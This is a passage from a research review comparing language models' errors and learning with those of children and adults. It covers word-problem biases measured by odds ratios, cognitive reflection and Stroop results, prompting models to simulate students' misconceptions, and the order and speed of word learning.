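| Compare models of equal accuracy | Shows the same effect as the others | Can show an effect that the others lack |
| Predict the wrong answer | Gives many different wrong answers | Often gives the one that people give |
| Test more capable models | The effect disappears once models can do the task | The effect remains in models that can do the task |
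| Look for errors that people don't make | Makes many | Makes few |

No single test can show whether a shared error is a human-like bias or a weak model's failure. Using matched pairs of problems, Opedal and colleagues found that most models did worse on inconsistent comparisons, such as "Mia has 4 more pens than Leo" when the question is about Leo. But if a solver has to turn that sentence around before using it, any solver that sometimes gets a step wrong will do worse. Carrying is also an extra step for a child, yet most models had no trouble with it. This makes a general weakness with extra steps less likely as the explanation, though a carry may not be a separate step for a model.

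### The same bias at 16 and 90 percent accuracy

The difference in percentage points is a poor measure of bias when models differ greatly in accuracy. When the models wrote out their steps, LLaMA2 7B solved 16.4 percent of the consistent problems and 6.0 percent of the inconsistent ones, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 90.4 and 72.4 percent. GPT-4 Turbo seems more biased in percentage points, with a drop of 18 compared with 10 for LLaMA2 7B. But inconsistent wording lowered LLaMA2 7B's accuracy by almost two thirds and GPT-4 Turbo's by only a fifth, which suggests that LLaMA2 7B is more biased.

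Odds give a fairer comparison. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, and the odds ratio compares the two kinds of problem:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{con}/(1-p_{con})}{p_{inc}/(1-p_{inc})}$$

The odds ratio is (0.164/0.836) / (0.060/0.940), or about 3.1, for LLaMA2 7B and (0.904/0.096) / (0.724/0.276), or about 3.6, for GPT-4 Turbo. By this measure the two biases are similar. With 500 problems of each kind, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 2.0 to 4.8 for LLaMA2 7B and 2.5 to 5.1 for GPT-4 Turbo.

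The reason for using odds comes from the Rasch model, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability, $\theta$, from a problem's difficulty, $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

In this model, the log odds of a correct answer are $\theta - b$. If inconsistent wording adds a fixed amount to a problem's difficulty, it lowers the log odds by that amount for every solver. But the gap in accuracy, measured in percentage points, is smaller for solvers who get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

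GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 89.2 percent of the consistent problems, almost as many as GPT-4 Turbo, and 87.8 percent of the inconsistent ones, for an odds ratio of only 1.1. High accuracy therefore does not determine the size of the bias, and neither does low accuracy. LLaMA2 7B with written steps and the chat versions of LLaMA2 13B and 70B answering directly each solved 16.4 percent of the consistent problems. They solved 6.0, 11.8 and 14.8 percent of the inconsistent ones, for odds ratios of 3.1, 1.5 and 1.1. If the effect came only from being bad at word problems, these three ratios should be similar.

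GPT-3.5 Turbo may have had an advantage because it had also corrected the problems' grammar. The researchers kept only the inconsistent sentences that it had not reworded as consistent ones, and these may be easier for it than most inconsistent sentences. It also showed some bias when it answered directly, with an odds ratio of 1.6.

When LLaMA2 13B Chat wrote out its steps, its gap grew from 5 points to 38. Its odds ratio also rose, from 1.5 to 5.1, so the bias itself seems to have grown along with the model's accuracy.

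For the Hungarian pupils in the survey of comparison problems, the odds ratio was about 4.1, close to GPT-4 Turbo's, although the tasks were different. Odds ratios have weaknesses too, because guessing distorts them on multiple-choice tests and they become unstable when accuracy is near 100 percent. A model that solves 499 of 500 easier problems and 498 of 500 harder ones has an odds ratio of about 2 because of a single answer.

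### Intuitive errors that came and went

The accuracy figures for word problems don't show which wrong answers the models gave. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) does record wrong answers for cognitive reflection test problems, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In one of its 150 problems, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents.

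They classified each answer as correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) or atypical (any other wrong answer). The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of errors that were intuitive.

| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical | Intuitive share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
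| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The smallest models failed in ways that people seldom do. For example, GPT-1 answered one problem with "a lot". Their correct answers were mostly accidental, because these models tended to repeat the number that appears most often in the question, which is the right answer in one type of problem.

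Davinci-003's errors look far more human, and they don't seem to come from weak math skills. After it saw 30 solved examples, its accuracy on problems like the one about the camera rose from 0 to about 78 percent. It may simply have learned a formula from the examples, but it could at least do the arithmetic.

The intuitive errors then largely disappeared in the ChatGPT models. Most of their answers included written reasoning, but ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right when told to give only a short answer. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that further training with human feedback, or practice on similar problems, may explain the change. The newer models in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* also avoided such errors.

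This disappearance does not prove that the earlier errors were unlike people's, because more able people also make fewer intuitive errors. The mix of errors is better evidence. No model in the table matches people on both accuracy and mix of errors. Davinci-003 had a human mix but was right far less often than people. In the two results closest to human accuracy, at 28 and 59 percent correct, most of the errors were atypical.

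### Abilities that a test can hide

A weak model may also have the ability being tested but fail because of how the researcher asks. Developmental psychologists call such obstacles task demands. For example, a three-year-old might understand a story but forget the question about it.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked whether auxiliary task demands hurt less capable models more, as they seem to do with younger children. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters in an easier and a harder format. For puzzles, a model either chose among given answers or produced its own. For grammar and word prediction, they either read the model's probabilities directly or asked it a question. They measured the difference between the formats in log probability for word prediction and in log odds for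 the other three tasks.

The difference was larger in smaller models on three of the four tasks: number-pattern puzzles, grammar judgments and word prediction. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the Pythia models mostly did not follow the pattern. Ten training checkpoints of one model, OLMo 7B, gave similar results, with the easier format revealing its abilities earlier in training. Hu and Frank caution that a small model does not stand for a young child.

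The cognitive reflection test was the exception. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they preferred atypical answers to both by a wide margin. A researcher who offered only the correct and intuitive options could wrongly conclude that the small models reasoned better, when they had not processed the problem well enough to make the intuitive error.

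*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study two years later, found a similar gap between formats. It gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published data from adults. In one task, the models answered general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, people were more confident in the right one about 71 percent of the time. The models' stated confidence was higher for the right one only 57 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. But when confidence was measured from the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers to each question, the figure was about 71 percent, across the 48 models for which the team could calculate it. The models' poor confidence ratings were therefore mostly a failure to report information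 they had.

### Reading the word instead of the color

CogBattery also includes the Stroop task, in which people see a color word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the color of the ink. In the text version, a written color label replaces the ink. Models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 percent when the word and color agreed to 55.5 percent when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. Based on these averages, the odds of a correct answer were about 10 times higher without a conflict for models and 3.3 times higher for people, so models' lower accuracy when the word and color agreed does not fully explain their larger drop.

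The models made the same error as people, answering with the word instead of the color. They did so on 37.6 percent of conflicting trials, compared with 4.2 percent for people, and this error made up most of the models' mistakes. Predicting the specific wrong answer doesn't show whether the models have a human-like bias here, because a model that misunderstood the instructions and simply repeated the word would also make this error on every conflicting trial, and would be right whenever the word and the color agreed.

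Much of the effect seems to have been a capability limit, judging by the larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop in accuracy was only 4 points bigger than people's, with an interval from 3 points smaller to 14 points bigger. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people. The remaining effect is about the size of the human one but probably has a different cause. The usual explanation for the effect in people is that reading is more automatic than naming a color, but the models had to read both the word and the label.

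The memory tasks gave clearer examples of errors that people don't make. In the 2-back task, a participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Models and people both made more false matches on lures, letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong position. But the models also claimed a match for 33 percent of ordinary letters, compared with 7 percent for people, so a study that looked only at lures might wrongly report a human-like weakness of memory. Forgetting can't explain the models' errors, since the earlier letters stayed in view.

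The larger models still showed this excess, at 35 points. A failure to understand the task can persist as models grow, just as a bias can. Of the 32 models that did better than chance on 2-back, only three reached 80 percent accuracy averaged over matches and non-matches, and all three reasoned at length before answering.

Other memory tasks no longer measured memory because the text stayed in view. Models repeated nine digits in order 75 percent of the time, against 33 percent for people, but repeated three digits backward only 61 percent of the time, against 96 percent. Models recalled 13.5 words from a list of 16 on the first attempt and got slightly worse with repetition, since they had nothing to learn with the list still in front of them. People started at 7.2 words and gained about one and a half per attempt. Hou and colleagues did not give people the text versions, so some of the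 differences may also come from the changes to the tasks.

### Does a smaller model make more childlike errors?

If children make errors because their memory and experience are limited, it might help to limit a model in the same way. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an attempt to do this with GPT-2. It compares children's speech with text from variants that had fewer layers, fewer attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other), shorter internal vectors for each word, less context or less training.

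None of the variants produced childlike language. This fits the results on cognitive reflection, where the smallest models made atypical errors. Children's speech has gaps, but it follows patterns, as in "goed". There is no reason to expect that removing layers from a network would produce the same patterns.

The experiment shows that a small model is not the same as a young one, but the researchers go further than it allows when they conclude that current language models are poor theories of how people acquire language. They tested ways of restricting one architecture. A network that could see what people were talking about, or that learned to speak in order to get things, might make different errors.

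### Telling a model to be a child

Researchers can also prompt an unmodified model to act like a child. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation contained one of two false-belief tasks. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look.

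Older simulated children generally gave more correct answers and spoke in longer sentences. Milička and colleagues take this as evidence that models can perform below their actual ability. But GPT-4 often got the Maxi task right even when simulating a one-year-old. GPT-3.5 was most convincing when the prompt simply stated the child's age or included a real transcript of a child's speech, while GPT-4 was most convincing when it first explained, as an expert, how children come to understand other people's beliefs.

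In one simulation of a two-year-old, the model answered "Cupboard!", which is correct. It added a note saying that a child of two would not yet understand that Maxi had missed the move, and would therefore say cupboard. The note correctly described why two-year-olds fail, but a child with that misunderstanding would name the new location.

Both tasks are famous, so the models may just have followed published accounts of when children pass them. A harder test would use an error that children make but few people have written about.

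A smaller persona test in the word-problem study replaced "Let's think step by step" with "Let's think step by step as a grade-school child would". Mixtral 8x7B Instruct became slightly more accurate, going from 85.4 to 88.6 percent on consistent problems. The child prompt did not produce a reliable carry effect in any model.

Opedal and colleagues report no substantial change overall, but their results contain two large exceptions. Without the child prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B was 9 points better at comparisons than at transfers, the opposite of the pattern in children. With the prompt, it was 22 points worse at comparisons. The base version of Mixtral already did worse at comparisons, and the prompt widened the gap from 4 points to 20. The instruction-tuned versions did not shift this way, so instruction tuning may make models less responsive to a persona. The researchers would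 have to try other personas, such as an accountant, to be sure that the word "child" caused the shifts.

Later work on stronger models has mostly found that telling them to answer as weak students has little effect on their accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on questions from medical licensing exams, English reading tests and the SAT, an American college entrance test. They told the models to answer as weak, average or strong students, and accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. As a weak student, GPT-5 solved 91.4 percent of the SAT mathematics questions, compared with 92.4 percent without a role. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the medical questions as a weak student than without a role.

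Those prompts barely described a weak student, and more detail might have helped. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tried prompts that guided a model through deciding how a student would answer. The most elaborate prompt had the model first judge whether an average pupil in a given grade would get the question right, and then give either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. They tested 11 models on 489 questions from the American national assessment in grades 4, 8 and 12. The prompts changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across all grades in both mathematics and reading.

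Some weaker models scored close to the average pupil in mathematics without being told to play a role. Srivatsa and colleagues regard this as incidental, and a similar score doesn't mean that the models got the same questions wrong as pupils did.

### Giving the model a specific misconception

Models reproduce a student's mistake much more reliably when the prompt names the mistake than when it asks for a weak student. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) used 30 documented misconceptions about the programming language Python. One is the belief that the computer always checks both halves of an "and" condition, when it skips the second half if the first is false. Six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 test questions correctly. When the prompt described a misconception and told them to answer as if they held it, they gave the matching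 wrong answer 85 to 97 percent of the time.

Models specialized for programming were worse at keeping to a misconception. Qwen3-coder returned to the correct answer on 53 percent of the questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes started with the misconception, then dropped it partway through and solved the problem correctly.

The task was easier than these figures suggest. Half the questions were true-or-false, so any wrong answer to those counted as the misconception. No students took part, so the results don't show how often real beginners would choose these answers. More importantly, a model that works out what follows from a false rule in its prompt is reasoning correctly from a false premise, which an experienced programmer could also do without being confused about Python.

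This may still be good enough for training teachers or testing tutoring software. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, set three requirements for a simulated student, which a pupil with the smaller-from-larger subtraction bug can illustrate:

- **Fidelity of error:** The pupil should apply the bug wherever it matters, answering 35 to 52 − 27 and 57 to 81 − 38.
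- **Epistemic consistency:** Her explanations should follow from the bug, and she should keep it on similar problems and through a conversation until some teaching gives her a reason to change.
- **Boundary of competence:** She should still get 58 − 23 right, because it needs no borrowing, and she should not solve an equation that she has never learned to solve.

A model that made random mistakes at the right rate would fail all three. But the standard of consistency may be too strict, since most of VanLehn's pupils with bugs did not keep the same ones overnight. We need data from repeated tests to specify well how much instability to include.

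### Why knowledge is hard to suppress

Yuan and colleagues call the difficulty a competence paradox, because developers train a model to be as capable as possible and researchers then ask it to behave as if it were not. People can forget something or never learn it, but a prompt changes only the text that the model continues, not its parameters. The model can still do whatever calculation produces 25 for 52 − 27, and instruction tuning has generally rewarded it for giving that answer.

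Playing a weak pupil is also harder than solving the problem. A real pupil with a subtraction bug follows her procedure, which produces errors on some problems and not on others. The model has to predict which problems she would fail, work out the wrong answer she would write, and stay consistent with her earlier answers. A description of the bug provides most of the information needed for this, while "Act like a weak student" provides none, which probably explains why Yeltekin's models did so much better than those told only to be weak.

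Researchers can instead train a model on students' errors. As the studies of tutoring dialogues and faulty working showed, small fine-tuned models can reproduce a particular mistake more often than much larger prompted models. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) describes a method that needs no labeled examples of misconceptions. It generates mistakes, trains one model to simulate students and another to infer their misconceptions, and uses both models to generate better data.

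However, training can remove knowledge that the simulated pupil should keep. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on students' dialogue also damages a model's factual knowledge and reasoning. A pupil who cannot borrow in subtraction still has unrelated knowledge, such as what a plastic spoon is. If the simulated pupil loses that knowledge, its errors will again include ordinary failures of a weak model.

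Some researchers use weaker models on purpose. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, models that were worse at mathematics often simulated struggling pupils better than highly proficient models did. Another approach is to use a group of different models to represent a class of students. In one such attempt, described in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the difficulty of university database questions for the models correlated at only 0.35 with their difficulty for real students. A weak model makes errors without being prompted to imitate a struggling pupil, but those errors may not resemble pupils' errors, so researchers still need the five tests to find out which ones do.

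### When models stop failing children's tasks

As of late 2026, frontier models rarely fail tasks designed for children, so their accuracy is weak evidence of whether they share children's difficulties. Even a score of 100 percent on both versions of a matched pair doesn't prove that a bias is gone. Suppose a model solves 99.9 percent of consistent word problems and has the same odds ratio as GPT-4 Turbo, 3.6. It will solve about 99.6 percent of the inconsistent ones. In 500 pairs, we would expect one error or none on the consistent problems and about two on the inconsistent ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 pairs, we would expect about 10 and 36.

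Generating 10,000 pairs is easy, but they need careful checking. If the problem generator makes a mistake in one pair out of 200, the 50 faulty pairs will outnumber the real errors. Reading the model's probabilities is more efficient where the company allows it. If a model gives "13" a probability of 0.3 percent on the inconsistent pens problem and 0.1 percent on the consistent one, a reversal error is more likely on the inconsistent problem, even though the model will almost always answer 5.

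Harder problems will produce more errors, but not necessarily the relevant ones. A model may fail a ten-step problem because it lost track of a number, while a nine-year-old may fail a one-step problem because they didn't understand the word "more". A problem hard enough for a frontier model to fail may also be too hard for any child to attempt. Moreover, the problems that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for students. Li and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of their models could solve about a third of the SAT mathematics questions in the hardest third for students.

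Small open models and checkpoints from early in training are therefore more useful than the best chatbots for studying errors as they happen. Frontier models can instead be used to predict what children will get wrong, which doesn't require making the same errors. But a more capable model doesn't always predict better. When Li and colleagues showed models the correct answers and asked how difficult each question would be for students, GPT-5's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several student roles raised the correlation to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to noise canceling out, since no single role worked reliably.

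## Do models learn in the order and at the rate that children do?

Language models mostly don't learn in the same order or at the same rate as children. They learn the most common words first, while children start with names for people and things. Children's word learning also seems to speed up with age, but the models tested so far learn at a steady pace. A few grammatical skills appear in the same order in both, though the evidence is limited.

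### Checkpoints as ages

To study learning over time, researchers give the same test to a series of training checkpoints, treating early ones as younger children and late ones as older children. As *Language acquisition* points out, they can test a network as often as they like without affecting what it learns, which they can't do with a toddler.

But training time differs from age. A child's memory and processing speed improve greatly in the first three years, while a network has the same number of parameters and the same memory span throughout training. Researchers also usually program a network to make smaller adjustments as training goes on, so it learns more slowly over time.

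A network also trains on the same text many times. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, trained models for twenty passes through their text. A checkpoint halfway through that training has been trained on every sentence ten times, so the remaining passes add repetition but no new language. A child half as old as another has heard about half as much language, and almost none of it ten times word for word. The text is also usually in arbitrary order, so a model may process a conversation with a four-year-old before one with a baby.

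The alternative is to train a separate model on each amount of text. Frank also did this, training ten models on each of 18 samples that ranged from half a million words to 24 million. Each sample contained the one before it. Every model trained until it stopped improving, so the differences between models reflect the amount of text rather than the length of training. This is a much better stand-in for a child's growing experience, but it leaves out maturation, and each model starts from nothing, whereas a three-year-old builds on what she knew at two.

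### Which words come first?

In the first large comparison of word learning, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Chang and Bergen tracked 611 words from parents' vocabulary checklists through the training of four networks. Two networks read text from left to right, and two used the words on both sides. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 sentences. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest value it reached in that model. For children, they used the age at which half say the word.

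The table shows how each property affects the age of acquisition when the other properties stay constant.

| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Earlier | Much earlier |
| Concrete, like "ball" | Earlier | No effect |
| Short | Earlier | Later |
| Noun | Before verbs and adjectives | After verbs and adjectives, in the left-to-right models |
| Function word, like "if" | Last | After verbs and adjectives, in the left-to-right models |
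| Mostly found in long sentences | Later | Later, in three of the four models |

The words that all four models learned first included "a", "the", "of" and "was", while children's first words included "mommy", "ball", "woof" and "uh". Early in training, the models' predictions largely reflected how common each word was, regardless of context. Later predictions also reflected which words tend to follow which, and subtler patterns came only after that.

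Word frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when the models learned words, but 1 percent in children. The figure for children understates the role of frequency because function words are extremely common but learned late, which hides the effect of frequency among words of the same kind. For Spanish nouns alone, *From Exposure to Expectation* found a correlation of −0.59 between frequency in adults' speech to children and age of acquisition.

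Chang and Bergen concluded that a learner with only text would rely on word frequency far more than children do. They think children learn concrete nouns early because children can see and handle the things they name. The left-to-right models learned English verbs and adjectives more easily than nouns, so the structure of English sentences probably doesn't explain why children learn nouns early. Nouns may not come first in every language, however, since some studies have found that children learning Korean or Mandarin acquire verbs first.

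One objection is that the models were trained on the wrong text. Sentences in their training data, which came from books and Wikipedia, averaged 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in the speech children hear. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, addressed this by training small GPT-2 models on three collections, including the 100-million-word BabyLM text and the CHILDES part of it alone.

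Ficarra and colleagues also questioned what should count as a model having learned a word. A model can have low surprisal for "dog" in sentences that contain it and still predict "dog" where it doesn't belong. They therefore used nine measures, which covered sentences with and without the word and included comparisons with a much larger model. They treated a word as learned when its curve leveled off.

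None of the nine measures correlated with children's ages of acquisition more strongly than 0.31 in either direction, on any of the three collections, so even the best accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Training on CHILDES did not make the order more childlike than training on the BabyLM mixture. Most of the measures agreed poorly with one another, so a word's age of acquisition in a model depends on the measure used. A researcher who tries enough measures will find one that gives results somewhat similar to children's.

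The evidence is mixed on whether a trained model's surprisal improves predictions of when children learn a word. In 2023, Eva Portelance and colleagues reported that it did. The Spanish study, from August 2026, found almost no improvement for 225 nouns that children learn between 16 and 30 months. Frequency and word length accounted for 37.5 percent of the variation in age of acquisition. Adding surprisal raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points across three models and two kinds of sentence. Children did tend to learn nouns with higher surprisal later, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.31, but mainly because those nouns were also rarer.

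Surprisal from one of the same models, mGPT, did predict how long 45 Chilean adults looked at each word in a text, even after allowing for frequency and length. Short sentences spoken to children give the model less context than these texts do, so the study also limited the context to the previous three words. The effect on reading weakened but remained. Short contexts therefore don't explain why surprisal added so little for children, and a good fit to adults' reading is not evidence that a model captures what matters for learning words. However, the frequencies came from recordings of only seven children, and the study did not test verbs or function words.

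Feng and colleagues found a similar result in English, using models trained on speech from families' homes. They took a formula that predicted when children learned words and replaced frequency with the models' surprisal. None of the versions with surprisal predicted this more accurately than the original.

### The order of grammatical skills

The evidence on grammar is more encouraging, but it covers only three skills. *Language acquisition* used data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. The children produced simple sentences first ("The boy sang"), then questions such as "What sound does a cow make?", then relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang"). The researchers trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, each with a different random seed. Every 100 training steps, they checked whether each copy preferred the correct singular or plural verb in English sentences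 of these kinds. In 46 of the 48 copies, accuracy on the three skills passed 55 percent in the same order as in the children.

The paper calculates the probability of this happening by chance as (1/6)^46. That would be right if the copies were independent, but they had the same design and trained on the same text. They also tended to learn the full set of skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74. If something in the shared text or design set one arbitrary order for all of them, the chance of that order matching the children's would be one in six.

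The models hadn't really mastered the last skill either. In "The boy that the girls see sings", the nearby noun "girls" suggests the wrong verb form, "sing". The models never did better than chance on relative clauses of this type, and they only just reached chance on the equivalent test for the second stage. They scored above 55 percent overall because the nearby noun often suggests the right form.

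The order also depends on how learning is defined. When the researchers instead recorded how long a model took to reach 90 percent of its final accuracy on a skill, agreement in simple sentences was among the last of the 64 skills learned, and one type of long question was among the first. They suspect that noise can push skills with low final accuracy past this threshold early.

Tan and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by running DevBench on 32 of its checkpoints. On the vocabulary test, OpenCLIP resembled young children at first and adults later, the trend described earlier. The tests of meaning showed no such trend. During training, OpenCLIP's word associations hardly changed, its resemblance to infants' looking behavior rose and fell, and its judgments of which pictures are alike became less like adults'.

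Rising accuracy alone could explain the vocabulary trend. Fully trained models of different designs also showed the trend, and they are not successive stages of learning, since different teams built them from different data.

### Why successive chatbots are not successive ages

Accuracy is also the main problem with treating GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 like a child at six, nine and twelve. Companies release new models because they are more accurate, and older children are more accurate too, so scores will rise across both series on almost any school test. Matching scores would not show that the same problems are hard for a model and for children in a given grade.

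Developers may change a model's size, design, training text and tuning all at once between releases, and they seldom say how, so a new release is not simply the old one with more experience. One version of GPT-3 mostly gave intuitive but wrong answers to trick questions. These errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT, possibly because of extra training with human feedback. Someone who treated the two models as a younger and an older learner might conclude that learners rely less on intuition and more on reflection as they mature. Later models are also more likely to have been trained on published studies of children, including the tests themselves.

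Checkpoints from one open model avoid most of these problems because they share a design and training text. To control for accuracy, a researcher could compare checkpoints with finished models that score equally well and see whether the checkpoints' errors are more like children's.

### Children speed up

The order in which children learn words is weak evidence of how fast they learn them. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. In a study published in August 2026, Frank tries to measure how word learning speeds up with age and looks for the same speedup in language models.

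Psychologists often picture word learning as filling buckets. Each word has its own bucket, each time the child hears the word adds a drop, and the child knows the word when the bucket is full. Frank turned this into a formula by starting from the Rasch model, which the previous section used for word problems. Here the log odds that child *i* says word *j* are the child's ability, $\theta_i$, minus the word's difficulty, $\delta_j$. Ability grows with age *t*, in months:

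$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right) + \log H$$

Here $\xi_i$ is how efficiently the child learns, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365. If the exponent $\kappa_i$ is 1, every drop is the same size and knowledge grows in proportion to experience. If it is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

Suppose a child has a 1 percent chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. By 36 months her age has doubled. With an exponent of 1, the odds also double, and she has a 2 percent chance of saying it. With an exponent of 11.5, the odds grow by a factor of $2^{11.5}$, or about 2,900, and her chance is 97 percent.

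Frank fitted the formula to checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Each child's parents had completed at least three checklists, because a single one can't distinguish a child who learns efficiently from one whose learning is speeding up. Frank also trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of English from CHILDES, roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. This text included the children's own utterances. Frank then estimated an exponent for each of 609 words from how steeply the word's surprisal fell as the amount of training grew.

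The last column of the table applies that second method to the children as well, with a correction for averaging over many of them.

| Data | Children | Exponent from the formula | Exponent from the models' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
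| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Language models | | | 1.2 |

The models' exponents clustered around 1 whether Frank used checkpoints from one training run or separate models trained on growing samples, so repeated passes through the text don't explain why the models failed to speed up. Chang and Bergen's four networks, trained on books and Wikipedia, had similar exponents.

The children's results were also stable. A version of the formula without acceleration fitted far worse in all five datasets. Because it lacked acceleration, it had to spread the ages at which children learn the words from 5 to 254 months, which would mean that people don't learn some toddler words until age 21. Restricting the analysis to easier or harder words barely changed the exponent.

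Frank also compared how much learners gain from additional data. A language model's average surprisal, or loss, usually follows a scaling law:

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the surprisal that no amount of training could remove, and *B* and $\beta$ are constants. For these models $\beta$ was about 0.32, so each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the surprisal that was still removable ($1 - 2^{-0.32} \approx 0.20$). That share was the same at half a million words as at 12 million. Frank calculated the equivalent share for children and found that it rose with age. Part of this rise is automatic, because a child who has learned most of the words on the list has few left to learn. But that effect alone cannot raise the share above 1, and the children's values were well above 1.

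### How much of the acceleration is real?

Frank states several limits. The evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment. The checklists record what children say, so they reflect growth in speaking skill as well as in word knowledge. The exponents describe groups much better than individuals. For Norwegian children with five earlier checklists, allowing for acceleration improved the prediction of the next one in 92 percent of cases, but giving each child a separate exponent was no better than using one for all of them.

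The exponent also depends on the age at which counting starts. Frank counts from birth, although newborns aren't learning words. By a rough calculation, counting from nine months would lower the exponent for a two-year-old from 11.5 to about 7, which is still far above 1.

A harder problem is that the formula fixes how much chance is involved. Under its assumptions, a child who has had twice the experience a word requires still has a one-in-three chance of not saying it. Without acceleration, the chance of saying a word can therefore rise only slowly with age. But if children reliably start using a word once they have had enough experience with it, the chance will rise steeply even without acceleration. The checklists can't distinguish these two possibilities. Surprisal is an average over many sentences and falls gradually, so some of the difference between 1 and 10 may come from comparing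 a yes-or-no measure with a graded one.

The number of times children hear a word before they say it is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how steep the curves are. Frank estimated this number from how common each word is in speech to children, and found that words learned later needed fewer exposures. Steady accumulation predicts a much shallower decline. The relationship was fairly strong for nouns, where age of acquisition accounted for 38 percent of the variation in exposures, and weak for verbs, adjectives and function words (3 to 13 percent).

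So children probably do speed up, though how much is uncertain. They don't seem to hear more speech as they grow, since recordings from four studies showed no significant change between 8 and 36 months in how many words an hour adults say around them. Frank suggests that maturation is one cause, since older toddlers recognize words faster and remember more. Another is that children learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup next to a strange object will guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the strange object. Large language models can also learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but generally only after training on far more words than a child hears.

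### Attempts to close the data gap

Frank suggests acceleration as one explanation for the data gap, the difference between how much language children and models need. Feng and colleagues estimate that a child encounters 10 to 100 million words in early life and that a modern model trains on 1 to 10 trillion, at least 10,000 times as many. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by improving the models and by making their training more like a child's experience.

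The **BabyLM Challenge** focuses on the learner. Its fixed limits on training text have led to more efficient designs, such as GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in gaps. This advantage may not extend to the smallest datasets, since GPT-BERT did no better at grammar than GPT-2 when trained on the speech of Feng and colleagues' 20 families. Presenting simple text before complex text, as one might for a child, has not improved results. Early evidence also suggests that models learn less from speech to children than from BabyLM's mixture. The challenge's best-known test, BLiMP, measures accuracy rather than resemblance to children.

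The challenge can't show why models learn more from some text than from other text, because everyone in it uses similar text. **Baby Scale**, a study by Feng and colleagues, trained a separate model on transcripts from each of 20 families. The largest set of transcripts had about 726,000 tokens, little more than Frank estimates a child hears in a month. Models trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55 percent on grammar, barely above chance, and results differed by several points between families with similar amounts of speech. The better datasets tended to have more predictable word pairs and more varied grammatical patterns. But the team examined 175 features of only 25 datasets, so some of these associations are likely to be coincidences.

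Baby Scale did compare its models with children's ages of acquisition, which surprisal predicted no better than frequency did. That analysis pooled the children. It would be more revealing to test whether a model trained on one family's speech knows the words that family's child knows, rather than the words other children know.

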